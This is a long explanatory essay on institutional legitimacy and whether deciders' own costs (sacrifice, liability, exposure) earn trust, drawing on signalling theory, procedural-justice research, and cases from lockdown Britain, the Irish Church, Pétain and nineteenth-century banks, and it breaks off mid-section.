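# Institutional Legitimacy When Decisions Cost the Deciders Nothing

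## What legitimacy is, and three ways a decider's costs can matter

Legitimacy is an institution's right to make decisions that bind other people, or the belief among those people that it has the right. Governments, courts, police forces and welfare offices rely on legitimacy because none of them can watch and punish everyone. One explanation of how institutions earn legitimacy is based on what decisions cost the people who make them. Leaders seem to have a better claim to obedience if they give something up, face punishment for mistakes, or have to live with the results than if they risk nothing.

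Suppose two people apply for the same disability benefit and both are refused. An official read the first file, decided that the applicant did not qualify and signed the letter. The applicant or a tribunal can ask her for reasons, and she may lose a promotion if she was careless. Software processed the second file, applying the same rules and producing the same letter, unsigned. If the second refusal still seems to carry less authority than the first, the outcome can't be the reason, because it was the same for both applicants. Possible reasons are that nobody listened to the second applicant, nobody in particular can explain the refusal, and nobody's career depends on its being right.

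### The right to decide, and the belief in that right

An institution has normative legitimacy if it actually has the right to decide, whatever people believe. It has perceived legitimacy if the people subject to it believe that it has this right and that they ought to obey it. A dictator may have only perceived legitimacy, and an honest court may have only normative legitimacy. In both senses, the right belongs to the decider, the person or body with the authority to make a decision, even if someone or something else carries it out. The decider in the second case is therefore the benefits office, or the minister above it, rather than the software.

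Max Weber, the German sociologist who set the terms for most later research, used the perceived sense of legitimacy, in which a regime is legitimate when its people believe it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) lists Weber's three main sources of this belief: long tradition, faith in a particular ruler (charisma) and trust in the legality of the rules. Weber cared about the belief because it holds a social order together more firmly than self-interest or habit does.

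The political theorist David Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, called Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster". Beetham argued that if legitimacy were only belief, the communist governments of Eastern Europe would have fallen in 1989 because their public relations were poor. Beetham held that power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, rulers and ruled share beliefs that justify those rules, and the ruled have shown their consent through a recognised act, such as voting or swearing an oath. To be justified, the rules must give power to people with the right qualities for it, and the arrangement must serve a general interest, not just that of the powerful. A decider's costs could bear on both requirements. For example, someone who gives up income to hold an office offers at least some evidence of public spirit.

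Beetham's objection also affects how to read the evidence on deciders' costs. Much of that evidence comes from asking people for their views, and he thought that asking people whether they believe an institution is legitimate was the wrong way to judge its legitimacy. His example was the British electoral system. Britain believed in representation, but its election results had drifted away from the votes cast. In his view, the system's legitimacy weakened before the public said so, and a survey in the meantime would have missed this. Surveys are still useful for measuring perceived legitimacy, but a steady score does not prove that an institution has kept its justification.

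Philosophers disagree about what normative legitimacy requires, and on some accounts a decider's costs are irrelevant. John Locke held that political authority needs the consent of the people under it. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, based authority on service. He held that an authority is justified if people who follow its directives do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, than they would by judging for themselves. Raz's test doesn't consider the decider's costs, and benefits software that assessed claims more accurately than any official might well pass it. John Rawls held that legitimacy demands less than justice, so an institution can have the right to make a decision that is unjust.

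German constitutional law has a stricter test for acts of the state. According to Engel's *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only officials whose appointment traces back through parliament to the voters may exercise public power, and any exception needs explicit justification. The signed refusal easily meets this test, while the software's refusal raises the question of which official exercised the power. But because the test concerns the official's appointment, she can meet it even if she has nothing to lose.

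Trust is a third concept, though Engel nearly equates it with perceived legitimacy. He argues that citizens cannot check for themselves how power is used, so their view of its legitimacy is essentially a matter of trust, which relies on signals. That seems right about how people form their views, but trust and perceived legitimacy have different objects. To trust an institution is to expect it to act competently and in good faith. A taxpayer can expect the tax office to make mistakes and still think it has the right to collect taxes, and can trust a friend's advice about money without owing the friend obedience. The psychologist Tom Tyler, in *Obeying the Law in America* (2001), reports that nearly everyone in the United States accepts a duty to obey even laws they consider mistaken.

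Researchers can also measure trust and legitimacy separately. The experiment in *‘I can see that it’s bad for them’* (2025) showed about 300 participants either fair or unfair treatment by police. Average trust was 3.70 among those who saw fair treatment and 3.01 among those who saw unfair treatment, while average perceived legitimacy was 3.28 and 2.80. The difference was larger for trust, so a result about trust is a poor substitute for one about legitimacy.

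### Fair procedure, a rival explanation

Tyler's research offers the main alternative to the idea that deciders must bear costs to have authority. In a 1990 study, he compared three influences on whether people obey the law in everyday life: how likely they thought they were to be caught, whether they saw the authorities as legitimate, and their own sense of right and wrong. Morality had the strongest influence, legitimacy came second and risk came last. In *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, Tyler (2009) defines legitimacy as the quality that makes others feel obliged to defer voluntarily. The finding has practical appeal because people who feel this obligation obey when no one is watching.

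According to Tyler, the feeling of obligation comes largely from how authorities reach their decisions. He interviewed people who had appeared in traffic court in Chicago, where judges commonly dismissed minor cases because they considered coming to court punishment enough. These drivers paid no fine and left with no record, but they were angry because they had wanted to present their evidence and get a ruling on it. Tyler names four things that people typically look for in a procedure: a chance to give their side, neutral and consistent application of rules, respectful treatment, and signs that the authority is honest and has considered their needs. He also cites a 1997 study in which people who felt that the police had treated them fairly were more likely to obey the law over the following six months.

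None of the four requires the decider to give up anything beyond the time it takes to listen. If Tyler is right, the second benefit applicant may resent the software simply because it gave her no hearing, and an official with complete job security who heard her out would do nearly as well as one who could lose a promotion. Simply comparing officials with machines cannot show whether the hearing or the personal cost matters, because using a machine removes both. The last item on Tyler's list still leaves room for the cost explanation, since people have to judge somehow whether an authority is sincere, and what the authority was willing to give up may be part of how they judge.

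The rival view also has weaknesses. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun's (2015) review, *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, found that perceived legitimacy shapes compliance and cooperation at least as much as fear of punishment does, and that fair procedure is central to legitimacy. But much of the support is correlational, and people who already respect the police may remember their encounters as fairer. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* reports that three decades of research have linked perceived fairness to perceived legitimacy, but finds little evidence that deliberate efforts to make policing fairer will raise public cooperation much. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) are similarly sceptical that fair treatment reduces crime, though they think it valuable in its own right.

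The most demanding test is a randomized trial by Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*. They gave 40 hours of training in fair procedure to half of 28 patrol officers working on 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Observers who did not know which officers had been trained rode along with the officers. The trained officers listened more, showed more respect and made over 60 per cent fewer arrests. Relative to the comparison streets, recorded crime incidents on their streets fell by 14 per cent, and residents' views of police harassment and excessive force improved. Perceived legitimacy hardly changed, either for police on the street or across the city.

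Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the reform movement's premise that fair treatment leads to legitimacy. They mention that this may be because trained officers supplied only around half to three-fifths of the police time on those streets, so residents still met untrained ones. Other experiments support Tyler's view. Posch, in a London School of Economics thesis that draws on a Scottish field trial and several online experiments, finds procedural justice central to how contact with the police affects their legitimacy. The importance of fairness may also vary by country. *Perceptions of police legitimacy and its influencing factors* (2026), a study from Guangzhou, cites earlier Chinese work in which the lawfulness of the police mattered more than their fairness.

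Fair procedure is very reliably associated with perceived legitimacy, and experiments can shift opinion by varying it. It is much less clear that an institution can raise its standing by training its staff to be fair. Even so, the procedural explanation has more evidence behind it than most explanations of legitimacy. Evidence that a decider's costs matter should show an effect when the procedure stays the same.

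### Accountability, step by step

Accountability combines the two explanations because it includes both a procedure and a possible cost. The word has become so popular that Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, compares it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposes a narrow meaning. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. With the signed refusal, the official is the actor and the tribunal is a forum. She gives her reasons, the tribunal tests them and rules on them, and she may face consequences at work if it rules against her.

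Bovens argues that accountability requires the last step, the possibility of consequences, because without it an actor is only supplying information. The consequences don't have to occur, and they can be informal, such as having to answer in front of television cameras. He also argues that openness alone is not accountability, because it doesn't require any particular forum to scrutinize the actor. By that standard, a benefits office that published its software's code would have made accountability easier but not yet provided it.

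Large organisations complicate the first step. Many people may contribute to a decision, and outsiders struggle to find out who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can respond by holding to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, every member alike, or each individual for his or her own part. Bovens thinks the last of these is morally the most adequate, but courts often choose the organisation because they then don't have to find a culprit. The choice greatly affects who bears the penalty, and it means accountability can exist without personal cost. A benefits office that explains its software's refusals to a court and obeys the judgment is accountable in the full sense, but a fine would come out of public money and its staff need not lose any of their own.

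### Sacrifice, liability and exposure

The costs a decider bears differ in when they occur and what they depend on. A sacrifice is a cost that a decider visibly accepts in advance, such as lost income, comfort or safety. A head teacher who takes a pay cut before asking the staff to take one has made a sacrifice, because she gives up the money whether or not her plan for the school works.

Liability is a penalty that a decider bears afterwards, and only if the decision turns out badly or was wrongly made. For example, a builder is liable for a roof if he must repair it at his own expense should it leak within ten years.

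Exposure means being subject to the effects of one's own decision in the same way as the people it governs. A town councillor who votes to cut the evening buses has exposure if she takes one home herself. She waits longer at the stop like everybody else, and if the cut pays for a better morning service, she gains from that too. She has exposure even though no one imposes a penalty on her and she has given nothing up beforehand.

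The official who signed the benefit refusal faces some liability, probably sacrifices nothing, and has no exposure unless she depends on the same benefit. People might miss having a human make this decision once software takes over, but it never cost the human very much.

### Information, incentive and fairness

A decider's costs can affect an institution's legitimacy for at least three reasons, which are easy to confuse because a single cost often provides all of them.

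A cost can inform the public about a decider's motives. Staff cannot see whether the head teacher believes the school is short of money, but they can see her pay cut, which she would be less likely to take if the crisis were an excuse. Economists model such acts as costly signals, which reveal a hidden quality because they cost more to those who lack it. This works only if the public knows about the cost.

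A cost can also give the decider an incentive to take care. People tend to take more risk when someone else bears the loss, which is called moral hazard. A builder who will have to pay for leaks has a reason to check the flashing. Bovens describes the same effect in public office, where actors expect a forum to judge them badly and adjust their policies beforehand. The incentive can work even if the public knows nothing, as long as the decider expects the cost and it depends on how well he or she decides.

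The remaining reason is fairness in who carries the burdens. Even if bus passengers accept that a councillor who drives home has good motives and that her calculations are correct, they may object that she has asked them to bear a burden she does not bear herself.

| Cost | Information | Incentive | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice: the head teacher's pay cut | Strong, if the staff can see it | Weak, since the money is gone whatever she decides next | She carries part of the burden |
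| Liability: the builder's duty to repair | Some, since a careless builder would avoid such a contract | Strong, unless an insurer pays | The loss moves to the person who caused it |
| Exposure: the councillor's bus | Some, if passengers know that she rides | Strong, if the service matters to her as it does to them | She bears what they bear |

An institution can lose one of these and keep the others. If the builder buys insurance that covers every repair, he has less incentive to be careful, but the homeowner still does not pay for the builder's mistake. If the councillor moves next door to the town hall, she no longer shares the burden, but the next election may keep her just as careful. A confidential fine can make an official diligent without the public learning anything from it. Conversely, a leader may make a well-publicised sacrifice and then decide badly because nothing further is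 at stake.

The three also affect different kinds of legitimacy. Information affects perceived legitimacy because it changes what people believe about a decider, and it can do so even when they are mistaken. Incentive first affects the quality of decisions, which counts towards normative legitimacy on a view like Raz's, though the public may never notice it. Fairness can matter to both kinds if people are right to think that those who impose a burden should share it.

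So the best replacement for a lost cost depends on why the cost mattered. If the benefit official's signature mattered as information, a long public record of honest decisions might replace it. If it mattered as an incentive, testing the software and auditing its refusals might produce the same care, or more. A cost that mattered for fairness is harder to replace, because better evidence of good motives and a lower error rate don't answer the complaint that the decider bears none of the burden.

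## How personal sacrifice makes a decider believable

Anyone who wants trust can claim to be acting for the common good, so people look for acts that an insincere person would avoid. A head teacher's pay cut, for example, is good evidence that her school is short of money only if a bluffing head teacher would have kept her salary. In the 1970s, the economist Michael Spence worked out what makes an act good evidence of this kind, though he was thinking of job applicants rather than leaders.

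### When a cost separates the sincere from the insincere

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who cannot tell when hiring how good an applicant will be, but can see how much education the applicant has. Education takes time, money and effort. In his example, one kind of worker is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Education does not make either kind more productive, but each unit of it costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers only a half.

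Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, which Spence called *y\**, and 1 to everybody else. A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − *y\**. If *y\** is above 1, that is less than the 1 he would get without it, so he doesn't get the education. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − *y\**/2, which is more than 1 as long as *y\** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly. The employer finds that the educated recruits are more productive and has no reason to change the rule.

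The sorting can be wasteful. A requirement of 1.9 sorts workers no better than one of 1.1 and costs the more productive workers more. If half the workers are of each kind, an employer who ignored education would pay them all 1.5, which is more than even the more productive workers have left after paying for their education.

The same reasoning applies to deciders. Trust is worth something to them, since people who trust a decider are easier to govern. A sincere decider will make a costly display if trust is worth more to her than the display costs. An insincere one will refrain if the display costs him more than trust is worth. Both things happen when

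cost to the sincere < value of trust < cost to the insincere.

Suppose trust is worth 10 to a decider, and that making a personal sacrifice takes 6 from a sincere decider and 14 from an insincere one. A sincere decider who makes the sacrifice has a net gain of 4, while an insincere one would have a net loss of 4, so only sincere deciders make it. A public that first thought 30 per cent of deciders were sincere can now be certain whether each one is.

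A sacrifice can separate sincere deciders from insincere ones even when it costs both the same, often because they want different things from the job. A pay cut of £10,000 takes the same amount from any head teacher. But one who hopes to build up the school over ten years has a lot to gain from the staff's trust, while one who took the post for the salary has little to gain once the salary has gone. If the cut costs each of them 8 units, and trust is worth 10 to the first but only 5 to the second, only the first has reason to accept it. A sacrifice fails to separate them if its burden depends on something unrelated to sincerity, such as wealth. A very rich politician who refuses a salary gives up almost nothing whatever his motives are, so voters learn mainly that he is rich.

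Spence pointed out that the cost of a signal may be correlated with one ability but not another, so a qualification can be informative for some jobs and useless for others. A decider's sacrifice may likewise be good evidence of courage but not of judgment. Spence also limited his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, and treated the cost of signalling as a substitute for that reputation. Governments and agencies deal with the same public for decades, so a long record could take the place of a sacrifice for them. A new or unfamiliar leader needs a sacrifice more.

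### What happens when a machine lowers the cost

Suppose the display is a long personal reply to everyone who complains, and software now drafts the replies, cutting the effort to a tenth of what it was. The effort is now 0.6 for the sincere decider and 1.4 for the insincere one. Trust is still worth 10, so the first gains 9.4 and the second 8.6, and both send the replies. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, gives the probability that a sender is sincere as 0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1), which is 0.3. This is the public's prior, the belief it held before it saw any replies. The sincere decider still finds the task easier, by the same ratio as before, but the replies don't help the public tell the two apart because the effort is now below the value of trust for both.

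A reply is worth less than 10 once the public stops treating it as proof, but the practice can survive. If people give senders 30 per cent of the trust they used to give, and give none to a decider who doesn't reply, then replying is worth 3, which is still more than either cost. Spence found an equivalent case in the job market, where every worker gets the education because any worker without it would look unproductive, and employers therefore learn nothing from it. An office may likewise keep sending warm letters for years after the public has stopped taking them as evidence of warmth.

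The public could in principle restore the old costs of 6 and 14 by demanding replies ten times as long, but someone has to read them, and a person who complained about a parking fine will not want twenty pages instead of two.

Deciders can also earn trust by agreeing in advance to pay for their mistakes, as the shareholders of many banks once did. Suppose the penalty for an error is 40. A careful decider who errs 5 per cent of the time expects to lose 2, and a careless one who errs 30 per cent of the time expects to lose 12. If trust is worth 10, accepting the penalty gives the careful decider a net gain of 8 and the careless one a net loss of 2, so only the careful one accepts. The careful decider's expected loss of 2 is smaller than the 6 that the sincere decider gives up by writing replies by hand, because the penalty falls mostly on careless deciders.

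If a machine makes the decisions, the human only signs them, and the machine errs 3 per cent of the time whoever signs, then both deciders expect to lose 1.2 from a penalty of 40. Both accept the penalty, so nobody can learn anything about the signer from the signature. The decisions are better, since even the careful human made more errors than the machine. Raising the penalty to 400 doesn't restore the information, because both deciders then expect to lose 12 and neither will sign.

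| Situation | Expected cost to the sincere or careful | Expected cost to the insincere or careless | Who accepts it when trust is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal replies without software | 6 | 14 | Only the sincere |
| Replies with software | 0.6 | 1.4 | Both |
| Penalty of 40, human decisions | 2 | 12 | Only the careful |
| Penalty of 40, machine decisions | 1.2 | 1.2 | Both |
| Penalty of 400, machine decisions | 12 | 12 | Neither |

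The signature becomes informative again if the signer's work changes the error rate. For example, if a careful signer checks the machine's output and cuts errors to 1 per cent, while a careless one leaves them at 3 per cent, any penalty between about 333 and 1,000 is enough to deter the careless signer but not the careful one, ignoring the time that checking takes. With human decisions, a penalty of about 34 was enough. The better the machine, the more severe the penalty must be to separate careful signers from careless ones, and an office might reasonably hesitate to impose such a penalty on its staff.

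### Showing that one believes it

People want to know what kind of person a leader is, and also whether she believes what she tells them. In *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich notes that people learn most of what they know from others, and that language let speakers exploit learners by saying things they did not believe. He proposes that learners evolved a defence, which is to give extra weight to acts that would seem costly to the speaker if he did not believe his own words. Henrich called these acts inferentially potent displays in this early version of the theory, but they are now usually called credibility-enhancing displays.

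Singh and Henrich (2020) give an example in *Why do religious leaders observe costly prohibitions?* Somebody tells you that a wild mushroom is safe to eat, and you hesitate, so she takes a bite. If she means what she says, she gives up almost nothing by eating it, whereas someone who thought the mushroom was poisonous would expect it to harm her.

Eating the mushroom easily meets Spence's condition, and many acts are both signals and displays, but the two theories explain different things. In a signalling model, the observer decides how to treat the sender, for example whether to hire her or vote for her. The number of sincere people stays fixed while others learn to identify them. In Henrich's model, the observer adopts the belief and eats the mushroom too. Henrich models how beliefs spread and shows that a belief and a costly practice can sustain each other, because the practice makes the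 belief convincing and people who hold the belief think the practice is worth the sacrifice.

Henrich uses the idea to address what he calls the Mickey Mouse problem. Millions of people know all about Mickey Mouse, just as millions know all about their god, but only the god has followers who organise their lives around him and might die for him. Henrich argues that a memorable story is not enough to make people commit themselves to it, and that the sacrifices of other believers help to persuade them.

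A health minister who takes a new vaccine in public gives people a reason to think she believes it is safe. Someone might get vaccinated for that reason and still regard her as a careerist. If she gave up her salary instead, the same person might come to admire her but still doubt the vaccine. A public display of belief can also spread a mistake, because someone who eats a mushroom to show that it is safe may be sincere and wrong.

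Outside religion, the evidence that displays change minds is modest but fits the theory. Singh and Henrich cite an experiment in which people were more likely to bet that a story was true after seeing others bet on it. Later research found that householders were more willing to install solar panels when the person recommending them had panels at home.

### Shamans, managers and believers

Singh and Henrich studied the Mentawai of Siberut Island, Indonesia, to test what people infer from a leader's self-denial. Mentawai shamans compete to heal the sick in return for meat. Across 44 healing ceremonies in two villages, families called the same shaman to 14, while the typical shaman in the records attended 3. Shamans must give up sex during their initiation and during ceremonies, and they may never eat eels, flounders, gibbons, three-striped squirrels or the white form of a local monkey.

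Some of these prohibitions are bigger sacrifices than others. When the researchers asked ordinary villagers which river animals they liked and ate most, eels came second. Nobody mentioned flounders when asked about sea animals. The villagers live inland, and several said they had never eaten one. Giving up flounder is hardly a sacrifice for a shaman there, which counts against any theory that explains the taboos by sacrifice alone. Singh and Henrich suggest that the taboos may pick out strange animals as well as tasty ones, so that avoiding them makes a shaman seem unlike other people.

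In the experiment, the researchers described two imaginary shamans to each of 96 villagers. Both shamans followed all the usual taboos. One also gave up either sex with his wife or three further kinds of game (pangolins, flying foxes and a species of macaque), while the other merely disliked chilli. The researchers then asked the villagers to compare the two on traits such as religious belief and cooperativeness. They excluded 28 people, most of them for failing comprehension and attention checks, and analysed the answers of the other 68. The estimated probability of choosing the self-denying shaman was 0.92 for religious belief, 0.88 for cooperativeness, 0.84 for supernatural power and 0.78 for being different from normal humans, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The results were similar but weaker when the excluded villagers were included.

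Because both characters kept the ordinary taboos, the experiment measured reactions to extra, voluntary self-denial. The researchers rightly list this as a limitation, but it also suits Spence's argument, because a taboo that every shaman observes can't help a family choose between them. The answers about supernatural power go beyond anything in Spence and look more like the faith in an exceptional person that Weber called charisma. They suggest that people may come to believe a leader who suffers is a special kind of being as well as an honest one.

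Sacrifice seems to help more ordinary leaders too. In *Cooperation as a function of leader self-sacrifice, trust, and identification*, De Cremer and van Knippenberg (2005) ran a public good experiment, a game in which players can keep their money or contribute it to benefit the whole group. Each player does best if the others contribute and he doesn't. People contributed more when their leader had made a sacrifice. They also trusted the leader more and identified more with the group, which statistically accounted for the effect on contributions. In a survey at a German multinational company, employees of self-sacrificing leaders likewise did more for the organisation than their jobs required.

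The experiment deserves more weight than the survey. Employees who already like their manager may be quicker to notice her sacrifices, and a survey taken at one moment can't rule that out. Both studies measured cooperation, which is not the same as accepting that the leader has a right to decide. Group members might pay into the pot because the leader's example makes them feel like a team.

In another laboratory experiment, reported in *Leader Self-Sacrifice and Leadership Effectiveness*, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg (2005) found that a leader's sacrifice raised people's productivity and their ratings of the leader, especially when the leader was not typical of the group. Signalling theory would predict this, because an atypical leader has to prove loyalties that followers could guess if she resembled them.

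Religious sacrifices can earn trust from people outside the faith. *Costly signaling increases trust, even across religious affiliations* (Hall, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) reports three experiments in which Christians rated how far they trusted Christian and Muslim individuals who did or did not give to religious charities or keep religious dietary rules. Participants reported more trust in those who did, whichever religion they belonged to. In a fourth experiment, the researchers described people as trustworthy or untrustworthy and asked how likely they were to have made such sacrifices. Participants thought the trustworthy people were more likely to have made them, again for both religions. These results are some evidence that people read sacrifice as a sign of general character and not just of loyalty to their own side.

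Observers may have more than piety in mind. In a study of veiling, Hellyer and colleagues (2026) found that visible religious markers affect trust through several social and political associations as well as perceived devoutness.

The trust that sacrifice earns may not be deserved. Northover, Quillien and colleagues (2024), in *Religious signaling and prosociality*, reviewed the research and concluded that people often see religious actors as especially trustworthy, but that the evidence on whether they are is unclear. An unbeliever can fake commitment by giving to charity or avoiding pork. Some communities' practices make faking riskier. At festivals in South India, villagers thank a goddess by smashing coconuts or walking over hot coals, and if the coconut stays whole or the walker falls, neighbours take it as the goddess's verdict on that person's morals. A believer who expects the goddess's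 favour may think the risk worth taking, while someone less committed has a reputation to lose and little to gain. Most sacrifices by politicians and officials have no such safeguard against faking. The Mentawai and Christian participants judged strangers from a few lines of description, and nobody checked whether the self-denying strangers would have behaved any better.

### When rule-makers break the rules

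If a sacrifice makes leaders believable, discovering that they never made it should make them less so. Simple arithmetic suggests that the damage will be larger than the original benefit. Suppose the public thinks that 70 per cent of rule-makers sincerely believe in a burdensome rule, and that a sincere rule-maker has a 2 per cent chance of breaking it in a given month and an insincere one a 20 per cent chance. Seeing a rule-maker obey for a month raises the public's confidence in her sincerity from 70 to 74 per cent, while seeing her break the rule lowers it to 19 per cent. People learn little from obedience because they expect it from nearly everyone.

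Events in Britain in May 2020 came close to a natural experiment. Newspapers reported on 22 May that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's senior aide, had travelled 420 kilometres to a family estate during lockdown with his child and his wife, who had suspected Covid-19. Other officials who had broken the rules had apologised and resigned. Cummings did neither when the story broke, and the government defended him.

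*The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) analysed 220,755 survey responses from 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales between 24 April and 11 June. The survey had begun before the story appeared. Respondents rated their confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic from 1 to 7, with people in Scotland and Wales rating their own devolved governments. Confidence in England began to drop on 22 May, fell most steeply around 25 May, when Cummings made a televised statement, and had not recovered by mid-June.

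General gloom about the pandemic does not easily explain the fall, because confidence in the Scottish and Welsh governments did not fall similarly, and neither did people's confidence in the health service or in their access to food and medicine. English confidence had also dropped after the government announced on 10 May that it would start easing the lockdown, but it had since stabilised and risen slightly.

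The evidence on behaviour is weaker. Adherence to the rules had been declining before the story broke, and the gap between England and the other two nations widened in the following three weeks. But England was also relaxing its lockdown earlier, which could have widened the gap even without the Cummings story. The survey question was about the government's ability to handle the pandemic, so it doesn't measure how many people concluded that the government had lost the right to impose rules.

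The arithmetic above treats the journey as evidence of whether the government believed in its own policy. Many people seem to have objected instead that it was unfair, an objection that would stand even if everyone in government sincerely believed that lockdown saved lives. In *Public opinion about the UK government during COVID-19*, an analysis of survey respondents' written comments, one respondent complained that people who had kept to the spirit of the rules "were not considered the same as those with influence". Heather Hallett, who chaired the public inquiry into the pandemic, took a similar view. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, she said the least the public could expect was that people who make rules will keep them.

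The Catholic Church in Ireland suffered a much longer and graver loss of authority. From the early 1990s, news reports revealed that priests had abused children and that the Church had covered it up. In *Credibility Enhancing Displays, religious scandal and the decline of Irish Catholic orthodoxy*, Turpin and Willard (2022) used a 2017 survey of 247 adults baptised as Catholics to compare the effects of this scandal with those of the religious practice people had seen at home as children. They divided respondents into 97 who still accepted the Church's teaching, 60 who called themselves Catholic but rejected the teaching, and 90 whom they classed as ex-Catholics, nearly all of whom had stopped accepting the teaching and calling themselves Catholic.

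| | Accept the teaching | Catholic, but reject the teaching | Ex-Catholic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious displays seen while growing up (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 4.88 | 3.81 |
| Average estimate of the share of priests who had abused children | 20.3% | 36.1% | 39.5% |
| Believe in God | 99% | 100% | 23% |

People who gave higher estimates of abuse among priests were more likely to have rejected the Church's teaching, whether or not they still called themselves Catholic. But their estimates did not predict whether they believed in God. People who had left Catholicism altogether were more likely to have seen little religious practice at home. They had heard the doctrines often, since almost everyone who answered a question about schooling had attended Catholic schools, but they had seen fewer people act on them.

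These results suggest that hypocrisy damages the authority of the hypocrites more than it damages the belief they preached. Catholics who had watched their parents pray and fast could stop obeying the bishops and keep their faith, because it had never depended on the bishops alone. The survey can't establish this firmly, because turning against the Church may have led people to give higher estimates of abuse, and adults may misremember how devout their parents were. It also can't isolate the effect of hypocrisy, since child abuse would destroy trust even in an institution that had never preached about sexual morality.

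### Verdun and Vichy

In each of these cases the public had some reason to withdraw its trust, but it can also keep trusting a leader whose sacrifice was real and whose later conduct was terrible. In 1916 General Philippe Pétain commanded the French defence of Verdun and became a national hero. In June 1940, with France defeated by Germany, he took over the government and told the French that he was giving the country "the gift of my person". Parliament voted him full powers the next month, and he set up the authoritarian Vichy regime, which collaborated with the Nazis.

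In *Heroes and Villains*, Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues (2020) measured how much a shared record of heroism helped Pétain. The French army rotated its regiments through Verdun to give them rest, and 53 per cent of the line regiments happened to serve there while Pétain was in direct command, between February and April 1916. The timing was unrelated to the character of the places that had raised the regiments. Those places had voted much like others in 1914 and lost similar proportions of their men in the war. The researchers then used a long-secret French intelligence list from 1945 that named 95,314 collaborators.

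The home towns and villages of regiments that had served under Pétain at Verdun produced about 7 per cent more collaborators than comparable places. The difference appeared for every type of collaboration, including membership of fascist parties and of the paramilitary groups that hunted Jews and resistance fighters. Between the wars these places had also moved to the right, voting against the communists in 1924 and increasingly for right-wing parties in the 1930s. Serving under Pétain elsewhere had no such effect, nor did serving at Verdun after he was promoted out of direct command.

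Cagé and colleagues interpret heroism as a costly signal. A hero has shown that he will put the nation before himself, so when he endorses a repugnant policy, people are more willing to believe that he does it for the nation's sake. The veterans of Verdun reinforced this message at home. They shared Pétain's glory, and their own honour would suffer if the country came to see him as a traitor, so they had a reason to stand by him. The researchers think this may explain why support in these places held up in 1943 and 1944, when Germany was plainly losing.

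The study compares places within France, where everyone knew of Pétain, so the 7 per cent leaves out any influence he had on the country as a whole. It is also indirect evidence about a leader's own sacrifice, because the soldiers at Verdun took most of the physical risk. A sceptic could attribute the result to loyalty among old comrades rather than to trust in a man who had made a sacrifice.

On either reading, the case illustrates Spence's point that a signal can be informative about one quality and not another. Pétain's record at Verdun was good evidence of patriotism and steadiness under fire. Because of it, people also trusted him to respect elections and protect French Jews, though it was no evidence that he would do either. His heroism gave his regime perceived legitimacy without making it more legitimate in the normative sense.

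### Effort as evidence

The sacrifice the public sees a decider make is usually work. A judge writes forty pages of reasons, or a planning officer visits the site before refusing permission. People can take this work as a sign that the decider gave the case some attention, because a decider who didn't care would have skipped it.

AI weakens this inference just as the tenfold fall in costs did. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes the problem in scientific publishing. A credible paper used to take so much effort to produce that publication was some evidence of real research. A fabricated study can now have the methods section, data, citations and technical vocabulary of a genuine one with none of the work. Submissions are also growing, while journals still depend on a limited supply of human editors and reviewers.

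Letters from a public office are open to the same doubt. A disability benefit applicant whose refusal letter went through her medical evidence point by point could once be fairly sure that an official had read her file. Software can now produce that letter in seconds. It may also have assessed her file more accurately than the official would have, in which case the decision is no worse. But she can no longer tell from the letter whether any person considered her case, and Tyler found that people look for signs of consideration, among other things, in an authority. Easily generated text may therefore weaken the legitimacy that comes from fair procedure as well as the legitimacy that comes from personal sacrifice.

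A signature can lose its value in the same way if the signer no longer has to read the document. Stanford Law School cites a claim-review system at Cigna, an American health insurer, which reportedly let company physicians deny claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Each denial still came from a doctor, and the letters were too vague for patients to tell how long the doctor had spent on their records.

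Sacrifices of money, comfort or safety are less vulnerable to automation, because a pay cut costs a minister just as much when software drafts the minister's letters. An AI company that holds back a profitable product also gives up revenue, however easily it can write the announcement.

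## How personal liability changes conduct and confidence

A head teacher's pay cut can show that she is sincere, but liability is also meant to improve her next decision. If a rule makes deciders pay for certain losses, they should take more care to avoid them, and outsiders who know about the rule should then become more willing to rely on the institution. Outsiders may not respond this way even if deciders do take more care, so evidence that liability improves conduct doesn't show that it earns trust.

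Banks offer good historical tests because most American bank shares carried double liability until the 1930s. If a bank failed, the owner of shares with a face value of $100 could lose the shares and owe up to another $100 towards the bank's debts.

### Bankers with rich wives

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2018) studies national banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. The president often dominated his bank and owned a large part of it. The about 100 presidents with detailed records held an average of 20 per cent of their bank's shares. All the presidents faced double liability, but how much they had to lose depended on when they had married.

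Under the old common law, a wife's movable property became her husband's when they married, and his creditors could take it. Between 1844 and 1862, every New England state passed a law that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The laws applied only to new marriages. In Massachusetts, which passed its law in May 1855, a banker who had married in 1854 was risking his wife's fortune along with his own, unlike one who married in 1856.

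Suppose a couple has $100,000, half of it from the wife's family, and the husband has put $40,000 of his half into bank shares. If the bank fails, he loses the shares and may owe $40,000 more. If they married before the law, they could be left with $20,000. If they married after it, they keep the wife's $50,000, because creditors can take only the husband's remaining $10,000.

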